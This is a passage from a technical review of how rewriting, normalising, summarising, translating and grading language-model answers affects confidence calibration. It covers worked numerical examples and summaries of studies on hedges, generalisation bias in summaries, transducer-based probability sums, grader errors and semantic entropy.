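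A shorter answer also tells the user less. Ellinger and Groh measure how much an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years, on a logarithmic scale where an exact day counts as 1, a year as about 0.54 and a century as 0.18. They therefore also trained the models to choose the level of detail themselves. The trained models gave coarser answers more often on questions where the original model's confidence was low. Low-confidence answers also have the most room for error if software keeps the old confidence c, because the share that can turn from false to true is at most 1 − c.

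Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had already graded answers at several levels of detail in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. They noticed that ChatGPT gave three different birth dates for one man, all in 1958, the correct year. They built a set of about 12,000 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each, from specific to general. Accepting the general answers raised the measured accuracy of ordinary outputs by about 5 points. The gain was nearly 20 points when a model sampled several answers and reported what they had in common. Yona and colleagues caution that general answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could guess that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia.

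Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, added a statistical guarantee. They sampled 100 answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, grouped the answers by meaning, and had a second model write statements that covered more and more of the groups. They used half of the questions to determine how many sampled answers a statement must cover to reach a chosen accuracy with high probability. Accuracy on the other half was within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit.

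Despite the title, this guarantees average accuracy, not calibration as defined here. The rewriting also doesn't always produce a weaker claim. At a high confidence setting, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task changed "May 8, 1994" to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The date doesn't imply this, so the rewrite can turn a true answer into a false one.

Adding detail to an answer can leave its confidence too high, because the new detail can make a right answer wrong but can't correct a wrong one. The correct confidence is the old confidence multiplied by the share of right answers for which the added detail is also right. For example, if a rewrite expands a year into a full date, and the day and month are right for half of the right years, a confidence of 0.8 should fall to 0.4. A program can add such detail without a language model, for instance by saving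 "1879" in a date field as "1 January 1879", which is wrong for nearly everyone born that year.

### Hedges and qualifiers

Removing "possibly" from "possibly born in 1961" leaves the birth year unchanged, so a calibrated confidence score shown next to the sentence is still correct. But if the hedge was the only sign of doubt, the reader sees a plain assertion. Removing a qualifier such as "in mice" or "in some patients" makes the claim itself stronger, so the original score may be too high.

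Several research groups have compared the confidence that a hedge conveys with the model's own confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses the score

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

with the average taken over all the assertions in a response. Decisiveness is how certain an assertion sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and confidence is how consistently the model makes the same assertion in repeated samples. Suppose "possibly" conveys 0.5 and the model gives the same year in 90% of samples. The gap is 0.4, and removing the hedge narrows it to 0.1. But if the model gives that year in only 50% of samples, removing the hedge widens the gap from zero to 0.5.

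*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that gives every confidence level equal weight. A model that never hedged would score about 0.5, because confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.5 below certainty. Current models' hedges therefore reveal only a little about their confidence. Even a high score wouldn't prove calibration, since a model can give the same false answer in every sample without hedging.

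Replacing each hedge with a fixed number, such as "probably" with 70%, can misstate a model's confidence because the same hedge doesn't always reflect the same confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 data sets. For each hedge, they computed a model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same data set and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one.

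The ranking of hedges from least to most confident seemed more stable, mainly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the categories. Without that category, the average rank correlation between data sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and it also fell clearly for most of the other models. The most stable information is therefore whether the model hedged at all, and a program that strips out hedges removes that information. Like the faithfulness scores, these results concern the model's internal confidence, not the truth of its answers.

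Terranova and colleagues did measure calibration and found that hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages, although the probabilities people attach to hedging words did not match the models' confidence. Two other projects change the hedges instead of removing them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to probability ranges from psycholinguistic studies and trains a model on answers hedged accordingly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) edits finished answers so that their wording conveys a calibrated confidence. It represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number. The edited wording can only be as good as the confidence estimate behind it, and the best estimate in its experiments required repeated sampling.

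### Numbers, units and translation

Converting 5 kilometres to 5,000 metres doesn't affect calibration. The effect of rounding depends on how a reader or grader interprets the rounded number. "About 8,800 metres" is less specific than "8,849 metres", so rounding can make the original confidence too low but not too high. But if a grader treats "8,800 metres" as an exact height, rounding makes nearly every correct answer wrong.

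Graders often allow a margin of error, and rounding can then make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Suppose an answer counts as right if it is within 1% of the true value. Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most about 0.5% if it begins with 99, but by up to nearly 5% if it begins with 10. An answer of 1,049 becomes 1,000, which is a new error if the true value is 1,049 and a correction if the true value is 1,000. The net effect depends on the numbers involved, so no formula based on c alone can correct the confidence.

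Unit conversion can add false detail. Changing "about 100 miles" to "160.9 kilometres" turns a rough claim into a precise one that is much more likely to be wrong. A conversion can also be mistaken. A rise of 2 °C is a rise of 3.6 °F, but a program that treats it as a temperature reading will report 35.6 °F. This error makes nearly every true answer false, whatever its confidence.

Translation, like a faithful paraphrase, leaves the confidence correct if the two languages make the same distinctions, but often they don't. Swedish has one word for a father's brother, "farbror", and another for a mother's brother, "morbror", so translating "uncle" as "farbror" adds a detail. If the uncle is a father's brother in half of the cases where "uncle" is correct, a confidence of 0.8 should fall to 0.4. Translating "farbror" as "uncle" removes the detail, so the old confidence may be too low but not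 too high. False friends can also change an answer's meaning. For example, the German "Billion" means "trillion" in English.

A faithfully translated answer can keep its original confidence, which may be better than asking the model for a new estimate in the other language. Terranova and colleagues found that models were consistently better calibrated in English than in other languages. They did not test translated answers, so their result is more a reason for caution about new confidence estimates than evidence for any particular translation method.

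### Summaries

A summary of a scientific paper may turn "the drug reduced pain in 60% of the patients" into "the drug reduces pain". Researchers call this overgeneralising. The new claim covers more people and is harder to satisfy, so a confidence that was right for the original is usually too high for the summary. Shortening a date to a year also makes a claim more general, but it has the opposite effect because the year is easier to get right than the full date.

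Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions without a quantity such as "60%" or "many", conclusions in the present tense instead of the past, and recommendations in place of descriptions. For 100 medical abstracts, they counted how many texts contained at least one such broad conclusion. The ranges cover three prompts:

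| Text | Share with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet summaries | 24–39% |
| DeepSeek summaries | 46–87% |
| ChatGPT-4o summaries | 65–80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B summaries | 76–93% |

Asking for accuracy did not reliably help. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the share of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek but fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models and abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly twice as high with this prompt as with a simple request for a summary. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not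 apply to current ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and did not check whether the broader conclusions were true, so their study shows that meaning changed but not that confidence became miscalibrated. The size of the calibration error depends on how many of the broader claims are false. Suppose 100 claims have a calibrated confidence of 0.8, and a model broadens 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. If a quarter of the true claims it broadens become false, and no false claim becomes true, the number of true claims falls from 80 to 68. The original confidence is then 12 percentage points too high. If all the true claims stay true when broadened, there is no error.

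A summariser that reads only the abstract may start from claims that are already too strong. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. In the other two, which covered the humanities and the social sciences, the sections differed little. The study used one publisher's journals and one model, which rated the strength of the language, not the strength of the evidence.

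Whether a summary is true can also depend on who reads it, so a single confidence cannot be right for two readers who interpret it differently. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret unquantified claims such as "the drug reduces pain" differently. The models may interpret such claims more broadly than their authors intended, and could then repeat the broader version in a summary.

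### Joining and splitting claims

If two claims each have a confidence of 0.8, the sentence that joins them with "and" is usually less likely to be true than either one. Among 100 such pairs, the first claim is false in 20 and the second is false in 20. If the errors always occur in the same pairs, 80 of the joined sentences are true. If they never do, only 60 are true. If the errors are independent, the share is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In general, for confidences a and b,

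a + b − 1 ≤ Pr(both true) ≤ the smaller of a and b,

with zero as the lower limit if a + b is less than 1.

The range of possible probabilities that all the joined claims are true widens quickly as the number of claims grows. Ten claims with a confidence of 0.95 each are all true between 50% and 95% of the time, or about 60% if they are independent. These limits hold only if the confidences are calibrated on the particular claims that the software joins. If the software tends to join claims from topics where the model is least reliable, even the lower limit can be too high.

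Joining with "or" has the opposite effect. Two claims at 0.8 give a sentence that is true between 80% and 100% of the time, or 96% if the claims are independent. Joining with "because" adds a claim about the cause. "The bridge closed in 1940" and "the bridge was unsafe" may both be true while "the bridge closed in 1940 because it was unsafe" is false. So the joined sentence can be true anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time.

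Splitting a sentence causes the opposite error, making confidence too low when each part keeps the confidence of the whole. If "A and B" is false, one part may still be true. Suppose 100 two-part sentences have a calibrated confidence of 0.64, and each of the 36 false ones has exactly one false part. Then 164 of the 200 parts are true, or 82%, so the old confidence is 18 points too low on average.

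A split can also remove context that a claim depends on. Removing "without treatment" from "Without treatment, the infection is fatal" leaves a stronger claim. "He was born in 1897" has no definite meaning until the name is restored. Restoring it is also a rewrite, and inserting the wrong name can make a true claim false.

The method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) scores rewritten claims again instead of keeping their old confidences. A model splits a long answer into short claims that can stand alone and gives each claim its own confidence, with the original answer still in view. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and scores those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the selected claims into a new text.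 This last step is another rewrite, but Goren and colleagues found that it kept most of the selected content and that the method largely preserved the links between claims.

They tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. Their main measure was the area under a curve that plots the share of unsupported claims against the amount of information retained, so a smaller area is better. On average, the area was 21% smaller for biographies and 13% smaller for the questions than when they simply deleted the uncertain claims. They also describe a way to choose the threshold so that the error rate stays near a target, and in repeated trials the actual rate was usually close to it. These results concern average error rates, so they do not establish that 80% of the claims with a new confidence of 0.8 are true.

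### Deleting claims

Deleting claims preserves calibration if the program chooses which ones to delete by confidence alone. A program that removes every claim below 0.7 keeps all the claims at 0.8, and 80% of those are still true. Overall accuracy rises, and average confidence rises with it. Random deletion also preserves calibration, apart from chance variation.

Deleting claims for other reasons can change the share of true claims at a given confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 claims at 0.8 confidence are true, and a fact-checker removes 15 false claims and 5 true ones. Of the 80 that remain, 75 are true, or 94%, so the old confidence is too low. If an editor instead cuts 40 true claims because everyone knows them, only 40 of the remaining 60 are true, or 67%, so the old confidence is too high. Calibration survives only if the deleted claims were true as often as their confidence implied.

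In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 questions and split the answers into 11,705 claims, of which 92.3% were supported by evidence. They scored how well the evidence supported each claim and deleted the claims with low scores. This left 10,823 claims, of which 98.8% were supported. By these percentages, about 770 of the deleted claims were unsupported and 110 were supported. If the original claims had carried calibrated confidences averaging 92.3%, and the deletions had affected all confidence levels equally, the remaining claims' confidences would be about 6.5 points too low on average.

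Huang and colleagues also tried replacing some claims with less specific versions instead of deleting them. This kept 11,085 claims, of which 98.7% were supported. They score a less specific claim as 0.6 of a full one, which implies that the program replaced only about 260 claims and deleted 620. They call this method calibrated because they set its cutoffs on separate data, aiming to keep unsupported claims below 10%. Like the guarantee from Jiang and colleagues, their method controls an average error rate but does not test whether individual confidences match observed frequencies.

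## How are the probabilities of normalised answers computed?

Drawing a random normalised answer from a language model is easy, because sampling a text and applying the function gives an answer that follows the pushforward exactly. Calculating the probability of a particular answer is much harder, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that the function turns into that answer. Under lower-casing, the probability of "ab" is the sum of the probabilities of "AB", "Ab", "aB" and "ab". Each extra letter doubles the number of source strings, so "paris" has 32 and a twenty-letter answer has more than a million. Most models can also write the same string with different tokens, for example "Paris" as one token or as "Par" and "is", and the sum must include every version.

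Sampling is often enough to estimate the probability of a common answer, but not of a rare one. An answer with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 95% of sets of fifty samples. Some applications also need the probability of every possible next letter or word in the normalised text, which requires the sum.

### Adding up the source strings

*Transducing Language Models* gives a method for computing these probabilities for any normaliser that a finite-state transducer can implement. A finite-state transducer reads text one symbol at a time, writes zero or more symbols in response, and moves between a fixed number of states, which are its only memory. Lower-casing needs one state. Rules that depend on context, such as separating a comma from the word before it unless a digit follows, need more. A transducer can also apply a fixed list of synonyms, but it cannot implement a second language model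 that judges which answers mean the same thing.

The method calculates the probability that the normalised text begins with a given string, and other probabilities follow from this. For example, the probability that "i" comes after "par" is the probability that the text begins with "pari" divided by the probability that it begins with "par".

Infinitely many source texts can produce a given beginning, since a text that starts with "Ab" counts towards "ab" however it continues. But the model's probability for the beginning "Ab" already includes every continuation, and one can calculate it by multiplying next-token probabilities. Four numbers therefore replace the infinite sum:

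Pr(output begins "ab") = Pr(text begins "AB") + Pr(text begins "Ab") + Pr(text begins "aB") + Pr(text begins "ab").

This shortcut needs a correction when later text can change earlier output. Suppose a function replaces "bad" with "ungood", as in the Newspeak of Orwell's *1984*. A text that begins with "ba" gives an output that begins with "ba" unless the next letter is "d". So

Pr(output begins "ba") = Pr(text is exactly "ba") + sum of Pr(text begins "ba" followed by c) over every character c except "d".

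If normalisation replaces "bad" with "ungood", and 10% of the model's texts begin with "ba", including 4% that begin with "bad", then 6% of the normalised outputs begin with "ba". The other 4% now begin with "ungood".

In this formula, the quotient contains the shortest beginnings that guarantee the desired output whatever follows, such as "bat" and "bac". The remainder contains complete texts that give the desired output although some of their continuations do not, here only "ba". To find both, the algorithm searches possible beginnings from shortest to longest. If every continuation of a beginning gives the desired output, it adds the beginning's probability and stops searching that branch. If the text itself gives that output but its continuations might not, it adds the probability of that complete text and keeps searching. It drops a beginning once no continuation can give the desired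 output.

The search ends only if the quotient and remainder are finite. *Transducing Language Models* proves that they are if the transducer has no loop that reads input without writing output and all its states are safe. A state is safe if the transducer can accept any further text from there, if only finitely many continuations remain, or if every possible next state is safe. Even a simple normaliser can break these conditions. For example, a function that strips leading spaces returns "paris" for "paris" preceded by any number of spaces, so the quotient is infinite.

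### The cost of the sum

Even a finite sum can have too many terms to calculate. The practical version of the algorithm therefore discards the least probable beginnings at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability. *Transducing Language Models* tests this on three conversions. Two turn a model over tokens into one over bytes (roughly, single characters) or over words, and are tested on ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The third turns a model of human DNA into one of amino acids, and is tested on 65 short proteins. Several DNA sequences encode the same amino acid, so here too the number of sources grows exponentially with length.

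The table gives results for models from the GPT-2 family. The error is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, between the next-symbol probabilities and those from a much stricter threshold:

| Conversion | Share discarded | Average error | Symbols per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to bytes | 0.1 | 0.038 | 77 |
| Tokens to bytes | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 6.5 |
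| Tokens to words | 0.1 | 0.0039 | 27 |
| Tokens to words | 0.001 | 0.000055 | 2.0 |
| DNA to amino acids | 0.1 | 0.028 | 9.6 |
| DNA to amino acids | 0.001 | 0.000071 | 1.8 |

Stricter thresholds are slower because they keep more terms. For the conversion to bytes, the average quotient grew from 62 beginnings at a threshold of 0.1 to 1,536 at 0.001 and 35,768 at 0.00001. At the strictest threshold, GPT-2 Large finished only seven of the ten paragraphs. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and speed.

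These errors come from comparing one pruned calculation with another, so they do not show how much probability pruning removes in total. They also concern the relative probabilities of the next symbols, so they would stay small if pruning removed the same share of probability from every symbol.

*Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* presents a method that prunes beginnings at random. The program is more likely to keep more probable beginnings, and it divides the probability of each one it keeps by the chance of keeping it. If a beginning has probability 0.02 and the program keeps it one time in four, it counts as 0.08 when kept, so its average contribution is still 0.02. The estimate of the whole sum is therefore right on average, and repeated runs show how much it varies.

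For GPT-2 Large and the conversion to words, ordinary pruning at 0.001 gave a lower probability than the new method on all ten paragraphs. The total shortfall was 33.4 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7. The pruned value ranged from about 79% of the new estimate on the best paragraph to about 0.05% on the worst. So the small errors in the table are compatible with a large total loss. The loss builds up with length, though, so a short answer should lose far less than these whole paragraphs did.

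A test with a much simpler model, where exact values were available, confirmed that pruning was at fault. Over ten paragraphs, the pruned value was wrong by nearly 100% and the random method by as little as 17%. The random method can also be much faster. With a simple DNA model, it reached the 200th amino acid in about five seconds, while ordinary pruning exceeded a five-minute limit at the 13th.

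The lost probability does not always matter. An earlier study had used pruned sums to calculate each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and to predict how long people look at the word. The unbiased method lowered the total surprisal by 106 nats but changed none of the study's conclusions. A word's surprisal depends on the ratio of two sums, and pruning can shrink either one more, so the estimate for a single word can be too high or too low.

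Neither paper measures calibration. By the theorem above, an exact sum would preserve full calibration for a fixed normaliser. Pruning can only lower the sum, so a calibrated 60% might appear as 58%.

### Incomplete sums

The simplest shortcut is to use the probability of one string and ignore other wordings of the same answer. This matters little for an answer such as "7" but a great deal for a full sentence.

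A less obvious version of this error occurs when software samples several texts and adds up their model probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done for semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. The calculation adds the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings in each class. Each string must be counted only once, because a string with probability 0.3 that appeared three times would otherwise contribute 0.9. But the sum still leaves out the probabilities of wordings that were not sampled.

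Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60%, spread evenly over 1,000 sentences, and gives the single string "Lyon" 40%. Ten samples will contain about six Paris sentences, each with a probability of 0.06%, and about four copies of "Lyon". Counting samples gives Paris about 60%. Adding the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings gives Paris about 0.36% and Lyon 40%, and if the software rescales these to sum to one, Lyon gets about 99%.

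### The top answer's share of a sample

Counting samples has a different bias, which is that it tends to overstate the probability of the most frequent answer, and that is usually the answer whose confidence is reported. An answer is more likely to be the most frequent when it happens to be sampled more often than its probability implies. For an answer chosen in advance, the share of samples is right on average.

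The bias is largest when answers are close. If two answers each have a probability of 50% and n is an even number of samples, the average share of the more frequent one is

0.5 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the samples. This is about 0.62 for ten samples and 0.56 for fifty, the number that Nakkiran and colleagues used. Even if each answer is right exactly half the time, the model will therefore look 12 or 6 points overconfident on such questions. With ten equally likely answers and ten samples, the average top share is about 27%, although every answer has a probability of 10%. If one answer has a probability of 90%, the bias is negligible, because that answer nearly always wins.

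More samples shrink the bias, but slowly. With two equally probable answers, it takes about 1,600 samples to reduce the bias to one percentage point. Picking the answer with one set of samples and measuring its share in a fresh set requires fewer samples. The chosen answer may not be the model's most probable one, but chance no longer inflates its estimated probability.

### Discarded outputs

Some outputs contain no answer that the software can extract. Suppose 56% of a model's outputs give the answer "Paris", 24% give another answer and 20% are unreadable. If the software discards the unreadable outputs and rescales the rest, the confidence in "Paris" rises from 56% to 70%.

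This is conditioning rather than a pushforward, because the discarded probability is not assigned to any result. A pushforward would put the unreadable outputs in a separate class, such as "no answer", and leave Paris at 56%. Conditioning preserves full calibration only if the same condition is applied to the true answers, which means also removing every question whose true answer is in the discarded class. Answer keys seldom contain unreadable entries, so there is usually nothing to remove. In that case, rescaling corrects the confidence if Paris is right 70% of the time, but adds an error of 14 points if it is right 56% of the time.

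Researchers also discard whole questions when the software cannot read the answer or the stated confidence. Kim and Kang did this in experiments that limited answers to 32 tokens. They lost few questions in most of their 20 combinations of model and data set, but about 10% in the worst case, because long answers often reached the limit before the model stated its confidence. Calibration measured on the remaining questions therefore applies mainly to shorter answers. For 1.7% of the answers they kept, the software had found the confidence with a backup rule. These readings were doubtful, but excluding them hardly changed the main result.

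A grader can also leave some answers ungraded. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested language models that could reply "cannot judge" when grading an answer. Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct. Discarding them lowers the measured accuracy if the remaining answers are correct less often. The verdict was also one of the least repeatable, so a second grading run would discard different answers.

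### When equivalence judgements conflict

A normaliser puts each answer in exactly one class, so if A shares a class with B, and B with C, then A and C are in the same class. Using a language model to compare answers in pairs doesn't guarantee this. The model may label "1912" equivalent to "around 1912", and "around 1912" equivalent to "1913", but "1912" different from "1913", in which case no function from answers to classes fits all three labels.

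The software still has to form classes, and the result can depend on arbitrary details. Suppose "1912" has a probability of 0.3, "around 1912" has 0.3 and "1913" has 0.4. A common shortcut is to compare each new answer only with the first member of every existing class. The order in which the answers arrive then determines the confidence:

| Order of arrival | Resulting classes | Top confidence |
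|---|---|---|
| "1912", "around 1912", "1913" | 1912 with around 1912; 1913 alone | 60% |
| "1913", "around 1912", "1912" | 1913 with around 1912; 1912 alone | 70% |
| "around 1912" first | All three together | 100% |

Merging all answers linked by a chain of judgements removes the dependence on order. But the classes then depend on which answers are in the sample, since without "around 1912" the two years would stay in separate classes. The theorem for fixed functions covers neither procedure.

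The available evidence on how often models contradict themselves in this way is indirect, because it concerns the quality of texts and not their meaning. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines the problem for ties, where a model rates A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) looks for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, among eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the model that judged them, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. For the worst-affected document, about 30% of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle. The contradictions were concentrated in documents whose summaries differed only slightly in quality. If the same holds for meaning, contradictions will be concentrated among near-synonyms, where a user most needs the model's judgement.

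### Wrong extractions and wrong grades

An extraction error can change both the confidence and the measured accuracy. Suppose a model always answers "Of the 27 members, 12 voted yes" and the software takes the first number. Every sample then yields 27, so the confidence is 100% and the answer counts as wrong, although the model was right every time. If the model writes this in half of its samples and "12 voted yes" in the rest, the confidence in the right answer is 50% instead of 100%.

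Grading affects only the accuracy, but it can change the measured calibration just as much. Feng and colleagues took 141 answers, of which human annotators had judged 115 correct. Exact match, which requires the same string as the reference answer, rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the wrong answers. The accuracy was therefore 82% according to the annotators and 48% according to exact match. A model whose confidences averaged 82% would match its accuracy under human grading but look 34 points overconfident under exact match.

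In a later test on 998 answers, Feng and colleagues compared nine graders, each of which gave every answer a score between 0 and 1. They checked the scores against human labels for 400 of the answers. The last column of this table uses their error rates to calculate what each grader would report, on average, for a model that is right 80% of the time:

| Grader | Average score lost by correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers | Reported accuracy if the true value is 80% |
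|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 | 15% |
| Overlap of words | 0.67 | 0.07 | 28% |
| Answer contains a reference answer | 0.28 | 0.06 | 58% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 0.15 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Language model that compares the answer with the references | 0.20 | 0.03 | 65% |
| FactForm, a language model that also looks up facts | 0.08 | 0.07 | 75% |

BEM comes close to 80% only because its errors in opposite directions cancel. It would do badly on a model that is usually wrong. FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults evidence retrieved using only the question.

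Grading errors can also lead people to choose the wrong confidence adjustment. In the test with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues used exact match to fit several adjustments and pick the best one for each model and data set. They scored the adjustments with the Brier score, where lower is better. The chosen adjustments improved on the model's stated confidence by 0.239 when answers were graded by exact match, but were worse by 0.103 when graded by the human labels. Someone who accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have lost 57 correct answers per 100 and avoided only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the score worsened by only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

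A single answer shows how the reversal happens. The stated confidence was 1.00, the adjusted confidence was 0.72, and the answer was correct. The squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08, in favour of the stated confidence. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which made them 1.00 and 0.52, in favour of the adjustment. In general, if a grader gives an answer the score s instead of the correct value Y, the comparison between confidences a and b shifts by

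−2 (a − b)(s − Y).

Here the shift is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, where a negative number favours the adjusted confidence. When exact match errs, it nearly always rejects a correct answer, so these shifts add up in favour of whichever method is less confident about the rejected answers.

The same mechanism explains a result from Kim and Kang. They compared the calibration errors of stated confidence and token probability, then replaced a lenient string comparison with exact match. The difference between the two errors changed by 0.181 on average when they measured token probability after a bare question, but by only 0.005 when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answer. After a bare question, token probability was usually below the accuracy and stated confidence was above it. Exact match lowered the accuracy, which brought it closer to token probability and further from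 stated confidence. After the original prompt, both were above the accuracy, so both errors grew by about the same amount.

### Which confidence method looks best?

Many studies compare confidence methods by how well they rank answers instead of by calibration. These studies usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

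Random grading errors lower this number without changing which method wins. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the case where each label is wrong with probability p, which is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66, so their order stays the same. Santilli and colleagues prove that the order can change if the errors are related to the confidence.

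The length of an answer affects both its correctness score and the confidence assigned to it. ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and its usual version penalizes extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, below the usual cutoff of 0.5, and counts as wrong. The probability of a string also falls with its length. A method based on string probability therefore gives low confidence to the long answers that ROUGE-L wrongly marks as incorrect, which makes the method look better than it is.

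Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders on four data sets and four models. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Using answer length as a measure of uncertainty did about as well as more sophisticated methods under several overlap and similarity scores, but came last when language models graded the answers. Of the graders, the language models agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers.

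Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a favourable grader. Perplexity, a score based on the average token probability, was among the three best methods in 12.5% of cases when grades were averaged over several language models, and in 44.4% when the most favourable grader was chosen for each case. When answer length was used as the score, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

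The grader does not always matter this much. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines SAPLMA, a small classifier that estimates from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Grading with exact match, ROUGE-L or AlignScore (a model trained to check factual consistency) gave closely related results. Grading with a language model also showed that the classifier did worse on unfamiliar data, but for one version of the classifier the drop was clearly smaller on some data sets.

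Using several language models as graders reduces random variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that averaging results from four graders roughly halved the standard deviation. Averaging does not remove errors that the graders share, such as those caused by gaps in the reference answers when the graders see nothing else. Feng and colleagues' annotators found 26 answers correct that were marked wrong in a data set. Language models that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while models that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

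## Are language models calibrated once their answers are reduced to meanings?

Base models are often calibrated over meanings when they answer directly and only the confidence in their top answer is checked. Instruct models are often overconfident, and models that reason step by step before answering can be overconfident or underconfident. Most of the evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who also explain how calibration over meanings could arise in a model that has only learned to predict the next token.

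The theorems on merging do not explain calibration over meanings, because language models are unlikely to be fully calibrated over strings, and merging can break weaker kinds of calibration.

### Semantic entropy

Earlier work used probabilities over meanings to flag doubtful answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, defined semantic entropy, the measure of how widely answers spread over meanings, as the entropy of the merged distribution q:

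semantic entropy = −sum of q(k) log q(k), over all classes k.

The entropy over meanings is zero if every answer means the same thing. In the earlier example, merging the three Paris strings, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 0.67 nats. The difference comes entirely from the choice between wordings of the same answer.

Researchers usually treat two answers as the same if each entails the other, according to a model trained to recognize entailment. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) argues for merging answers that are factually equivalent instead. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations in 2024, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers trained to predict it from a language model's internal states.

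Entropy cannot itself be calibrated because it is not the probability that an answer is right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, point out that earlier research mostly tested how well such measures separate right answers from wrong ones, and neglected calibration. A model can separate them perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if it has 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one, none of its answers at 80% are right.

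### Calibration for one normaliser at a time

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a normaliser B. For a question x, let q be the pushforward of the model's distribution under B, and let k* be the most probable class under q. The model is confidence-calibrated for B if

Pr(B(x, Y) = k* | q(k*)) = q(k*).

This is ordinary confidence calibration, applied to the merged classes.

A model may meet this condition for one normaliser and fail it for another. Suppose it always gives the year 1912 a probability of 50%, 1913 30% and 1921 20%, while the true year is 1912 half the time and 1921 otherwise. Its confidence in its top answer, 1912, is calibrated, because that answer is right half the time. A normaliser that keeps only the decade raises the confidence to 80%, but the 1910s are still right only half the time. Any claim that a model is calibrated over meanings therefore needs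 to specify the normaliser.

### Calibration and the training loss

During pretraining, the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is confidence-calibrated for B exactly when no reweighting of the top class based only on the confidence c would lower the model's average loss. The reweighting multiplies the probability of every string in that class by e^τ(c), where τ can be any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

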